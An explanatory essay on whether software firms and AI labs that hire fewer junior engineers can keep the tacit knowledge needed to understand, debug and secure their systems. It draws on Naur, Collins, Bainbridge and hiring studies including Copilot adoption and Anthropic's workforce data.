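# Can software firms and AI labs that stop training junior engineers still understand, debug and secure their own systems?

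## What engineers know about their own systems, and how firms keep it

Engineers keep working on a software system for years after its first release. They change it as customers' needs change, repair it when it fails and defend it against attackers, so they need to know how it works and why its builders made it that way. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. Junior engineers, those in their first few years of practice, have usually learned it by working on the system with more experienced colleagues. Software firms and AI labs are now hiring a smaller share of juniors, while coding agents (AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input) write much of the firms' code. Whether such firms will still understand their own systems depends partly on what this knowledge is and where it is kept.

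In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online shop stops taking payments from one bank's customers. The engineer on call finds a setting that sends those payments through an old server used for nothing else. She remembers that four years earlier the bank agreed to accept connections only from that machine, and that nobody has asked it to change the arrangement since. She checks the server, finds its disk full and clears some space, and the payments resume. An engineer who had joined the month before could have seen what the setting did but would not have known the reason for it. He might sensibly have moved the traffic to a newer server, and the bank would have refused the connection.

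Forgotten settings also cause real failures. In March 2023, Reddit engineers did a routine upgrade of Kubernetes, the software that spreads their programs over many servers, on their oldest cluster. According to iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — the Pi-Day outage (Reddit, 2023)*, the upgrade renamed a label on the servers. The cluster's unusual, years-old network setup used the old name to find the machines that direct traffic. After the upgrade it found none, and networking failed across the cluster.

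### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down and often could not. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that we can know more than we can tell. For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

This definition combines two kinds of knowledge that the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw separates in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026). She calls context implicit when nobody has stated it but someone could in principle infer it from other material, such as old notes and messages. Tacit knowledge is what people have never documented and often do not consciously put into words. The reason for the old server is implicit in her sense, since an email to the bank may still exist. To illustrate tacit knowledge, she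 describes a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. Experienced operators used to notice trouble coming from a new smell or a change of sound as they walked through the plant, but they no longer got those signals in the control room. A firm can recover implicit knowledge by searching harder or by making people write more, but neither helps much with knowledge that people cannot put into words.

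In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied whether experts could build a new kind of laser from written accounts alone. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people there, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. Success was easy to judge, because the laser either worked or did not. Nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or staff had moved between the two. Of the twelve links he traced between laboratories, four involved people moving for a long stay.

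Even the laboratories that passed on the skill did not know everything that mattered. One gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that tried to follow this could not make the shapes at all. Another filed them roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built a laser.

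Secrecy caused part of the trouble. Many of the physicists saw one another as competitors, and a member of the original laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". We therefore cannot tell from his study how much of the difficulty came from knowledge that nobody could write down and how much from knowledge that people chose to keep. The banister rail is better evidence for tacit knowledge, because there the obstacle was a mistaken idea of what was important. A later case involved a much longer delay. In the summer of 1999, Western physicists first repeated Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly the crystal stops vibrating, some 20 years after the Russians made them. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge that had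 not reached the West.

### Naur and the theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made a similar argument about software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the main result of programming is the understanding that programmers build up as they work, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory if she can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The theory of a program is its builders' understanding of why the program is the way it is and how to change it.

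Naur listed three things a programmer with the theory of a program can do that go beyond its documentation. She can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world it serves. She can also explain why each part is what it is. That explanation ultimately rests on her own judgment, because even when she cites a design rule, she had to judge that it applied. And when someone asks for a change, she can see which existing facilities the new demand resembles, and so where the change belongs.

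His evidence was two cases. In one, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full program text with notes, much written discussion of the design, and access to group A for advice. Even so, several of B's major proposals ignored facilities already in the compiler, which the documentation discussed at length, and added patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but various additions had made it ineffective.

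The other case was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full-time for several years, starting when it was still being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and from the annotated program text, and could not think of any other document that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but still regularly ran into trouble that the fault-finders cleared up easily.

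Naur called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results. Its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory, which Naur thought strictly impossible from the documentation alone. He admitted that a new team would rarely have only the documentation, since new programmers usually know something of the old team's theory. Even so, he advised firms to discard a dead program's text and let the new team solve the problem afresh.

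Two cases cannot prove that something is impossible, so Naur relied on a philosophical argument for that. He argued that to change a program well, a person must recognize that a new demand is like one the program already meets, and that nobody can reduce this recognition to rules, just as nobody can write rules for recognizing a tune or the taste of a wine. He aimed this argument at documents and fixed programming methods. It does not settle the matter for an AI model, which learns likeness from examples and needs no written criteria. Shaw doubts AI on other grounds, because many of the reasons behind a design were never recorded anywhere a model could learn from. She points to several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference in which researchers used AI to work out a system's design from its code. The tools mostly recovered the modules and their dependencies but largely missed the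 abstractions that had led to them.

### Where a firm keeps what it knows

Naur wrote about teams of programmers. Management researchers have asked much the same question about whole firms. They call what a firm retains from its past in people, routines, records and tools its organizational memory. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) summarizes the standard account, published by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson in 1991. In that account, a firm has five stores of memory: individuals, culture, transformations (its ways of turning inputs into outputs), structure, and the physical workplace, or "ecology". Walsh and Ungson added archives outside the firm. In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson noticed that the list omits the firm's own files and databases, and assumed this was an oversight. Leaving those out would be a large omission for a software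 firm.

| Store | In a software firm | When engineers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What each engineer remembers of past decisions and failures | Goes with them, except for what colleagues also know |
| Culture | Shared habits, such as what the team treats as a risky change | Outlasts single departures, but needs newcomers to take it up |
| Transformations | Procedures for reviewing code, releasing it and handling failures | Stays, though the reason for a step may go |
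| Structure | Which team owns which system, and who decides | Stays |
| Workplace | Who works near whom and overhears what | Stays, with fewer experienced people to overhear |
| Outside archives | Former employees, customers, suppliers | Stays available if someone knows whom to call |
| Internal records | Code, history of changes, documents, incident reports | Stays, and goes out of date |

The last column applies the scheme to software. Walsh and Ungson's paper reports no data on any of this, as Ackerman and Halverson complain. *Managing Organizational Learning Cycles*, an article in the management newsletter The Systems Thinker, says a firm would recover more easily from losing its records and systems than from losing its people. That is plausible, but it isn't based on any measurement.

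In *When does employee turnover matter?*, Hong (2025) studied information technology projects at 94 US federal agencies between fiscal years 2015 and 2021. Departures of IT staff delayed projects less where agencies had standardized their tasks, and less where the chief information officer held central authority. Both helped most when the people leaving were managers or had left by choice. Procedures and structure evidently help agencies keep something useful. But delay is a narrow measure, since a project can finish on time and still leave behind a system that nobody at the agency understands.

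In Fiedler and Welpe's survey of 122 people at firms with several units, standard procedures were associated with better organizational memory. Codification, which means recording knowledge and storing it where others can find it, accounted for the entire association. This suggests that procedures help a firm keep knowledge only if people also write things down.

Records also help only if the reader knows which ones to open. Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying a telephone helpline that answered employees' questions about benefits at a Silicon Valley company. In the first moments of one call, about a missing eye-care benefit, the agent used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper. Most of her mental work was knowing which to use. An engineer handling a failure similarly has to choose among dashboards, logs, old tickets and colleagues.

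MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* recommends that firms build what they have learned into work processes or a product's architecture, so that employees have less to remember. The online shop could have done this with an automated test that blocks any change to the bank's route and displays the reason. If someone who knew the reason had written such a test, it would have protected the setting long after the engineer left.

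### How juniors learn it

Naur thought that a new programmer could acquire an existing theory only by working closely with people who have it. He compared this to learning a musical instrument, where the student has to play under guidance. The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger described this kind of learning more generally in *Situated Learning* (1991), a study of apprenticeship in several trades. They argued that newcomers learn by taking a small but real part in the work and gradually taking on more central tasks. Apprentices to West African tailors, for example, began by finishing garments and learned to cut the cloth last, when they already knew how the pieces went together. The book does not compare apprentices with people who learned another way, so it explains how apprenticeship works but does not show that other methods would fail.

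Junior engineers have had a similar path. They fix a minor bug or add a small feature, and a colleague reads the change before it goes in. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) describes this code review as a way to share knowledge between junior and senior engineers as well as a check on quality. If a junior at the online shop proposed to retire the old server, he would hear about the bank during the review.

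Engineers also learn from failures, often by talking about them. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) opens with engineers at a large technology company still discussing an outage over lunch after their team had finished its formal analysis and written report. A configuration change had triggered the outage, which affected millions of users. In *We value possession of experience, but not its acquisition*, on the blog Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein complains that firms prize experience when they hire but neglect to build it in their existing staff. He thinks incidents build expertise only if people reflect on them and share what they found beyond the few who responded.

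Firms have a reason to share knowledge of a system widely. According to an article in ACM Queue, no one's mental model of a complex software system can be complete, so the people who run it each have a different one, depending on their role and experience. In a 2010 book reviewed by Taber (2013), Collins went further and argued that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to groups, not to any single person. If that is right, a junior engineer learns a system from a team, and even a very good mentor cannot fully replace that team.

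### General skill and firm-specific knowledge

Engineers have general skills that they can take to any job, such as knowing a programming language or having a sense of where to look when a program hangs. They also have firm-specific knowledge of their employer's systems and history, which an outside hire lacks on arrival. Either kind can be tacit, meaning hard to put into words.

Feng and colleagues' interviews with 20 engineers include examples of both general and firm-specific knowledge. They counted engineers with at most a year of full-time work as juniors, and those with at least five years, including one in an advanced role, as seniors. When asked for tasks that call on tacit knowledge, seniors favored one in which a web application freezes without showing any error. Two of its faults involved React effects and service workers, which are standard parts of web programming, so finding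 them takes general knowledge. A senior scientist at a design-tools company described a case that depended on firm-specific knowledge. An AI proposed code for training a model, and the code ran, but the company could not accept it into its codebase because it did not fit the company's own versions of two common tools. Another senior engineer said that a product's "true nature" is often held in mental models spread across people.

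A firm can hire senior engineers with general skill, but they still have to learn its systems from someone who knows them. Shaw reports that Ford found it had lost critical knowledge by trying to replace people with AI, and that it is trying to hire back senior engineers who built up that knowledge over years. The incentives to teach general skill and firm-specific knowledge also differ. A firm that pays to teach general skill may lose the engineer to a rival, so each firm has some reason to leave the teaching to others, and if they all do, the supply of senior engineers eventually shrinks. A single company can lose its firm-specific knowledge even while experienced engineers are plentiful.

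Whether firms can manage without juniors therefore depends on whether someone at the firm can still understand, debug and secure its systems. Understanding a system means being able to explain why it is built the way it is and what a change would do. Debugging it means finding the cause of a failure and fixing it in the time available. Securing it means finding weaknesses before attackers do. A firm might manage one of these and fail at another. A team can sometimes restore a service without understanding why it broke, and a system that works perfectly for its users may still be open to attack.

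People hold three main views on this question. Some expect firms without junior engineers to lose control of their systems, because nobody will be learning what the current senior engineers know. Others think senior engineers and AI can retain that knowledge together. A third group wants firms to keep hiring juniors but train them differently, because AI now does much of the small work juniors used to learn from.

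## How far junior hiring has fallen, and how much of the fall is due to AI

Most software firms have cut junior hiring, but few have stopped it entirely. AI explains part of the cut, but firms began hiring fewer engineers before AI tools could write much code. The size of AI's share matters because an ordinary slump would leave firms with few recruits for several years before hiring recovered, while a fall caused by AI could last as long as the tools keep improving.

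### The slump that came first

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) followed 5,414 large firms that together employ 38% of US programmers. During 2021, the firms' monthly hiring of technical workers (engineers and developers of several kinds) rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of their technical staff. Hiring started to fall in March 2022, as the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly. GitHub Copilot, the first AI coding assistant that many large firms bought, went on sale to them ten months later. Monthly hiring also fell at firms that had not bought Copilot by mid-2025, from 2.7% of technical staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

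The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that new graduates made up 7% of hires at the biggest technology companies. Those companies hired 25% fewer graduates than in 2023 and less than half as many as in 2019. These figures imply that their graduate hiring had already fallen by at least a third between 2019 and 2023, when few firms had made much use of AI coding tools. Graduates made up under 6% of hires at startups, and startups hired 11% fewer of them than in 2023 and over 30% fewer than in 2019.

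### What Copilot did to hiring

Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't gives misleading answers. The firms that went on to buy Copilot were larger than the others, employed a smaller share of juniors and had hired heavily in the 2021 boom. Raymond and Dillon compared the two groups before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Technical hiring fell about 10% further at the firms that bought Copilot, yet their technical workforce ended up almost 7% larger relative to the other firms, because they had kept the people they hired in the boom. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same comparison either that AI cuts jobs or that it creates them.

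To get around the problem, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews. All their firms already paid for GitHub, the service where engineers store code and check one another's changes. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Dillon works at Microsoft Research. Before Copilot went on sale, each firm had a date set to review its contract with GitHub's sales staff. At a large firm, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a new tool before engineers can install it, and the contract review brought those people together. Firms with an early review therefore tended to get Copilot sooner, for reasons that had little to do with their hiring plans.

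A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for one, and it was hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The review did not change whether most firms had Copilot, since they would have bought it anyway or still had not bought it. Raymond and Dillon therefore assumed that the whole drop in hiring came from the one firm in five that bought Copilot because of its review. Dividing the drop by that fraction, using quarterly figures and logarithms, gives 29% fewer technical hires a quarter at those firms due to Copilot. A firm that would have made the average 55 technical hires a quarter would make about 39 instead.

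The division also increases the uncertainty. The 95% interval around the 29% estimate runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%, so the study cannot rule out that Copilot had no effect on these firms' total technical hiring. The 7.6% estimate is more certain, because it comes directly from comparing firms that had been reviewed with firms that had not, and it is statistically distinguishable from zero.

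Both figures rely on the assumption that the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. If firms also set their budgets around the time of a review, they might have cut hiring for that reason. But Raymond and Dillon found no drop in hiring after reviews done before Copilot existed. Firms also hired no fewer accountants after the later reviews, though a general hiring freeze would have reduced accountant hiring too. The slowdown began about five months after a review, which fits a gradual rollout of Copilot better than a new annual budget.

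Reviewed firms showed no clear rise in layoffs or other departures. Departures of technical staff were 2.9% higher at these firms, a difference that could easily be chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. The total number of technical workers also hardly changed. The average firm had 823 and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6% fewer for a year would leave it about 16 people short, or 2% of its technical staff. A firm can therefore hire fewer newcomers for a year or two without looking much different. The people who know its systems are still there, but there are fewer newcomers who might learn from them.

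### Which engineers firms stopped hiring

Copilot could complete lines of code and answer questions about a codebase, so Raymond and Dillon tested whether hiring fell more in jobs that involve more coding. They had an AI model read descriptions of jobs that people had started before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each was coding. The share was 47% for software engineers, 15% for cybersecurity engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware. Hiring fell in jobs that were both junior and heavy in coding, but the fall was not clearly larger for coding-heavy jobs overall or for junior jobs as a whole. Among the firms that bought Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, with no detectable fall for experienced software engineers or for systems and infrastructure engineers.

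"Junior" here covers interns, trainees and early-career workers. These junior software engineers had earned their bachelor's degrees an average of 4.8 years earlier, so the group includes some people other firms would no longer call juniors. The study does not give separate results for complete beginners.

Raymond and Dillon suggest why firms might hire fewer juniors even though experiments have often found that novices gain the most from AI help on individual tasks. A junior's coding work tends to come in separate pieces that a manager can specify, hand over and check easily, so a firm can give those pieces to a senior engineer with an AI tool. Experienced engineers also design systems and answer for decisions, which makes their jobs harder to split up. The study could not measure how firms divided the work, or determine whether managers cut hiring because Copilot was already saving them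 work or because they expected it to.

The firms that bought Copilot did not stop hiring juniors. Raymond and Dillon's estimates imply that the junior share of new hires fell from 57% to 45% in jobs heavy in coding and rose from 54% to 68% in technical jobs with less coding, such as infrastructure and cybersecurity. Contract reviews did not change the chance that a firm hired both junior and experienced people in the same quarter. Some firms, including IBM, say they are hiring more juniors.

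Firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. Those they hired had about 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a graduate degree. External hires into these jobs fell by about 13%, while internal hires did not change significantly. Internal candidates may appeal to firms partly because they already have some firm-specific knowledge. But smaller junior intakes will eventually leave firms with fewer internal candidates.

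### How much of the fall is due to AI

Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring across all the firms fell 29%, from 55.3 to 39.2 people per firm per quarter. Copilot's estimated effect is also a 29% fall, but the match is a coincidence, because only about half the firms had bought Copilot by 2024. Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's contribution under three assumptions.

The most cautious estimate applies the 7.6% effect of reaching a contract review to every firm, which attributes 1.7 of the 16.1 lost hires, or 10%, to Copilot. The next applies the larger effect, but only to the share of Copilot's buyers that bought it because of a review, which gives 19%. The last assumes that every firm with Copilot cut hiring as sharply as those firms did, which raises the figure to 51%. Even then, about half of the drop has some other cause. Possible causes include higher interest rates, a correction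 after firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and changes in how the US taxes spending on software research.

Some of the other half may also be due to AI. Raymond and Dillon point out that AI may have reduced hiring in ways the study could not detect, and that 51% is not a strict upper limit, since early buyers might have cut hiring more than the firms in the estimate. The calculation also covers all technical hiring. AI's share of the fall is probably larger for junior software engineers, whose hiring fell most after firms bought Copilot.

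The hiring data also end in June 2025, before coding agents were doing much work at large firms. The average firm in the study was 47 years old and employed more than 8,000 people. Raymond and Dillon think agents could deepen the cuts or extend them to more senior engineers. They also think firms may start hiring juniors again, either because AI saved less work than managers expected or because seniors become scarce.

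### Why other studies give different figures

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study, found a much smaller effect on early-career workers. In its first version, from August 2025, their employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others (Fortune, 2025). The study used payroll records, which show who has a job. Employment changes more slowly than hiring, because most people who have jobs in a given month already had them the month before. A 13% relative fall in young people's employment and a 40% fall in hiring of junior software engineers could therefore both be right.

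Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, counted US job advertisements for software developers. In the year after ChatGPT's release, advertisements asking for three years of experience or less fell by 14% to 15% relative to those asking for four or more. This relative fall was mostly at larger firms and in larger labor markets. It was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none among mechanical engineers.

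The comparison with mechanical engineers helps rule out a general recession as the cause, and the comparison with related occupations helps rule out a slump across all computing jobs. But a slump that hit junior software developers hardest would still look like an effect of AI. There is some reason to suspect such a slump, because Westby and colleagues found that the balance of job advertisements shifted almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, which is very early for firms to have reorganized their work around it.

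The study also found that employers were asking for more experience under the same job titles. It sorts advertisements by required experience, so raising the requirement from three years to four turns a junior advertisement into a senior one. Part of the 14% to 15% may therefore be jobs that still exist but are now closed to beginners. Where firms still advertised for juniors, they put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but did not ask more often for AI skills.

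Another study, published in March 2026 by researchers at the AI lab Anthropic, found slower hiring of younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI but no mass unemployment, according to Rediff's *Anthropic Study* (2026). The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found such jobs had fallen by about 14% since 2024, with no similar fall for older workers, according to the listings site AI Directory.

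| Study | What it counted | Who counted as junior | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | People starting jobs at large firms | Interns, trainees and early-career staff | Firms still waiting for a contract review | Junior software engineer hires down about 40% at firms whose review led them to buy Copilot |
| Stanford study, reported by Fortune | People in jobs | Early-career workers | Workers in less exposed jobs | Down 13% |
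| Westby and colleagues | Job advertisements | Jobs asking for three years' experience or less | Jobs asking for four years or more | Down 14% to 15% |
| SignalFire | People hired by the biggest technology companies | New graduates | The same kind of companies in 2019 | Down more than 50% |

SignalFire's figure is the largest because it measures the whole fall since 2019, whatever caused it. The other three are attempts to isolate the effect of AI.

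Other studies find that AI has had no effect on employment, or that firms using it grow faster. Raymond and Dillon trace some of the disagreement to the two problems described above. In comparisons of occupations, a slump in the technology industry can look like an effect of AI, and in comparisons of firms, the earlier growth of AI's first buyers can look like a benefit of the tool. A finding of no effect can also be correct about total employment but leave out a change in who gets hired. At the reviewed firms, for example, the number of technical staff showed no clear change after a year, even though the firms were hiring fewer people.

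### Anthropic's own hiring

AI labs use the newest tools before most other firms do, so their hiring may show what coding agents add to the effects of Copilot. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, uses employment records, staff surveys, interviews and other data. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires between early 2025 and mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's passages on hiring.

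These figures are shares, and the company had tripled in size in the past year. By a rough calculation, its number of junior technical staff nearly doubled even as their share of technical staff fell by a third. Technical jobs fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce as the company added people in sales, finance and recruiting. For every 100 employees before the growth, about 61 were technical, and 13 of those were junior. For every 300 employees after it, about 168 were technical, and 24 of those were junior. The junior share of technical hires fell further, to a third of its old level, so Anthropic would have to hire three times as many technical people to take on the same number of juniors. Technical hiring did grow, but the passages do not give a figure.

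In January 2026, staff in core technical teams started to talk about needing fewer juniors, and by April the engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. Most managers said AI had led them to look for different skills.

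Two comparisons inside the company suggest that AI was at least part of the reason. In non-technical departments, juniors stayed at around a quarter of both hires and staff, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Those departments were also growing fast, so growth alone does not explain the fall among engineers. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, describes a chart in which junior numbers grew more slowly in roles where staff used Claude for more complex work. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than one between firms that got a tool at different times by chance. Managers at a fast-growing lab might have wanted more experienced engineers even without AI, and only the engineering teams may have had the money to attract experienced staff.

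According to the Korean summary, Anthropic released no raw data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. Anthropic also sells the tools whose effects the study measures, and investors might like to hear that it needs fewer people. That is a reason to be careful about how much of the change to attribute to AI, but less of a reason to doubt the hiring shares, which come from employment records.

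Press coverage has sometimes overstated the decline. The technology news site The Decoder ran the headline *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, but one in eleven of Anthropic's technical hires is still a junior. In the article, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Senior researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

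Anthropic's 9% is not obviously low for the industry either. SignalFire found that new graduates were already only 7% of hires at the biggest technology companies, though its count covers all jobs and Anthropic's "junior" may include people some years out of college. Anthropic's figures cannot be assumed to hold for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, which differ from it in age and size.

Anthropic's managers say they now put more weight on judgment and the ability to work alone, and less on technical expertise in a particular field. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) concludes that the company has cut junior hiring because managers think Claude can do the well-defined tasks juniors usually get, but do not yet trust it to show a senior engineer's judgment. He does not think the cause is that seniors know more about their fields. He doubts that the company has interviews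 designed to test judgment, and suspects that it tries to infer judgment from the usual coding and system design tests.

A new engineer cannot work out from good judgment alone why an old setting in a particular system must not change. If a company triples in a year, at least two-thirds of its employees have been there for less than a year. Most of Anthropic's staff, including many of the senior engineers, are therefore new to its systems and have to learn them from the minority who were there earlier or work them out with Claude's help.

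## The view that firms without juniors will lose control of their systems

Critics of the cuts in junior hiring ask who will take over from today's senior engineers when they leave. In his post on Anthropic's hiring, Hochstein called the fall in junior hires "unsurprising and depressing", because an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually have no seniors. In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, a talk at the QCon London software conference, the engineer Alasdair Allan (2026) argued that firms rushing to adopt AI coding tools are damaging their own supply of people who can supervise those tools. In *AI didn't kill your junior pipeline. You did*, Murphy (2026) blames employers for this and expects that in about five years they will find no seniors to hire.

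Their argument goes as follows.

1. Engineers become senior by doing junior work for several years, which teaches them how to structure a system and what tends to break.
2. Coding agents now do much of that work. Firms therefore hire fewer juniors, and the juniors they do hire get less practice.
3. Someone has to check what the agents produce, and recognizing a bad change takes a senior engineer's judgment.
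4. Firms run more agents every year and so need more checking, while their seniors leave and fewer people are learning to replace them. Eventually a firm depends on systems that nobody there can explain, repair or defend.

Allan thinks this will do the most harm in old systems. According to InfoQ's *How Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Engineering Progression* (2026), he said most engineering is work on heavily used systems that everyone agrees to retire but nobody has time to replace. Often, nobody who understood their rules is left. He said an agent can read the code but cannot look at years of customers' requests and see which parts the business depends on. Engineers used to learn this by working on such systems for years, but he expects juniors to ask an agent for a summary instead. Unmitigated Risk's *The Vanishing On-Ramp* adds that agents now finish many of the small, safe tasks before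 any person sees them.

The amount of work to check is also growing fast. According to Wilmers and colleagues, by August 2026 agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hochstein highlights their estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week. This overstates the burden, since nobody needs to read all of it, but engineers do have to choose what to check, and choosing well takes judgment too.

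The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an essay by Florian Herrengt that imagines a team trying for the fourth time to fix a bug that its AI cannot solve. Someone asks the engineer who built the feature where its data comes from. He doesn't know, so he asks Claude, and neither of them can tell whether the answer is true.

### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made a large part of this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Handling a failure takes more skill than normal operation, but automation has taken away the daily practice that kept the operator skilled. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and in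 a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy handling.

Bainbridge thought the same of knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone does little good. She reported "some concern" that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. This is an earlier form of the worry about junior engineers. She offered no measurements to support it and presented it as a concern that people had, not as a finding.

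She also saw a problem with asking operators to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. She recommended practice, either through a short period of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators almost never have to step in.

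Great Circle (2026), a consultancy that helps firms manage outages, applies this to software. Engineers who deploy, tune and repair a system learn what it looks like when healthy, usually without noticing. Auto-scaling, which adds servers as traffic grows, works so well that engineers stop thinking about it. Occasionally it starts so many servers at once that they overwhelm the database, fail to come online and start again in a loop. The engineers on call then have to understand something they haven't worked on for years. Great Circle thinks AI is having the same effect on a much wider range of work, and within months. A speaker in another talk published by InfoQ pointed out that engineers who install automation at least remember how things worked before, while those who join later are used to the automation just working.

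Bainbridge's comparison fits outages better than everyday coding. The operators she described might have had seconds or minutes to act, while an engineer reviewing a change can take an afternoon, ask a colleague and often undo a bad release. In an outage, the engineer on call has to understand an unfamiliar failure quickly, much as a plant operator does.

### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic calls the same problem in programming the paradox of supervision, because checking an AI's work takes the skills that relying on the AI may wear away. Anthropic (2025) described it in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a study of its own staff. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also compared 200,000 records of work with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August of that year.

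On average, the staff said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They mostly handed over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and kept design decisions for themselves. One reason was that Claude lacked their unwritten knowledge of the team's code, and explaining it could take longer than doing the task.

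Several interviewees described losing skills or missing the chance to gain them. One said that engineers who track down a hard bug build a picture of the system by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a gifted junior might suggest. It takes experience to see the danger. A senior engineer said he could judge Claude's answers because he had learned to program without it, and that if he had used it early in his career, he would have needed deliberate effort to keep improving.

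Other staff were not worried. One admitted that his skills were fading but said he could get them back if he needed them. Another saw little point in staying in practice because he did not expect programming to return to what it was before AI. Some thought they were learning faster because they could try out more ideas. A senior engineer missed having juniors come to him with questions, but believed that Claude answered their questions better and that the juniors learned faster.

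The survey recorded what these people believed, and Anthropic did not test whether anyone's skills or code reviews had got worse. About half of the respondents answered a general post on the company's message channels. The others were among 207 people whom the researchers contacted directly, of whom 31% replied. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so people with strong opinions were probably overrepresented. The answers were not anonymous, and everyone worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude. The best models at the time, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well over a year old.

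Some people who cite the survey overstate its findings. Allan told InfoQ that 80 to 90% of engineering questions now go to AI instead of colleagues, but that figure is one Anthropic employee's estimate for their own questions. About half the staff told Anthropic that the way their teams worked together had not changed.

### A firm that stops hiring

A simple model shows how quickly a firm would run short of seniors. Suppose it has 100 engineers: 28 juniors, 32 middle engineers and 40 seniors. Each year a tenth of every grade leaves, a quarter of the juniors move up to the middle grade, and an eighth of the middle engineers become seniors. Hiring ten juniors a year keeps each grade about the same size, but the firm then stops all hiring.

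| Years after hiring stops | Juniors | Middle engineers | Seniors | Total | Seniors as a share of all engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 32 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| 2 | 12 | 29 | 40 | 81 | 49% |
| 5 | 3 | 18 | 38 | 59 | 64% |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 6 | 28 | 35 | 81% |

Each year 10% of the seniors leave and the firm promotes 12.5% of its middle engineers to senior. In the first year four seniors leave and four middle engineers replace them, so the number of seniors stays the same. The firm is still promoting people it hired years earlier. After five years it has only two fewer seniors, its wage bill is much smaller, and its engineers are more experienced on average. The warning sign is that the number of middle engineers has fallen from 32 to 18.

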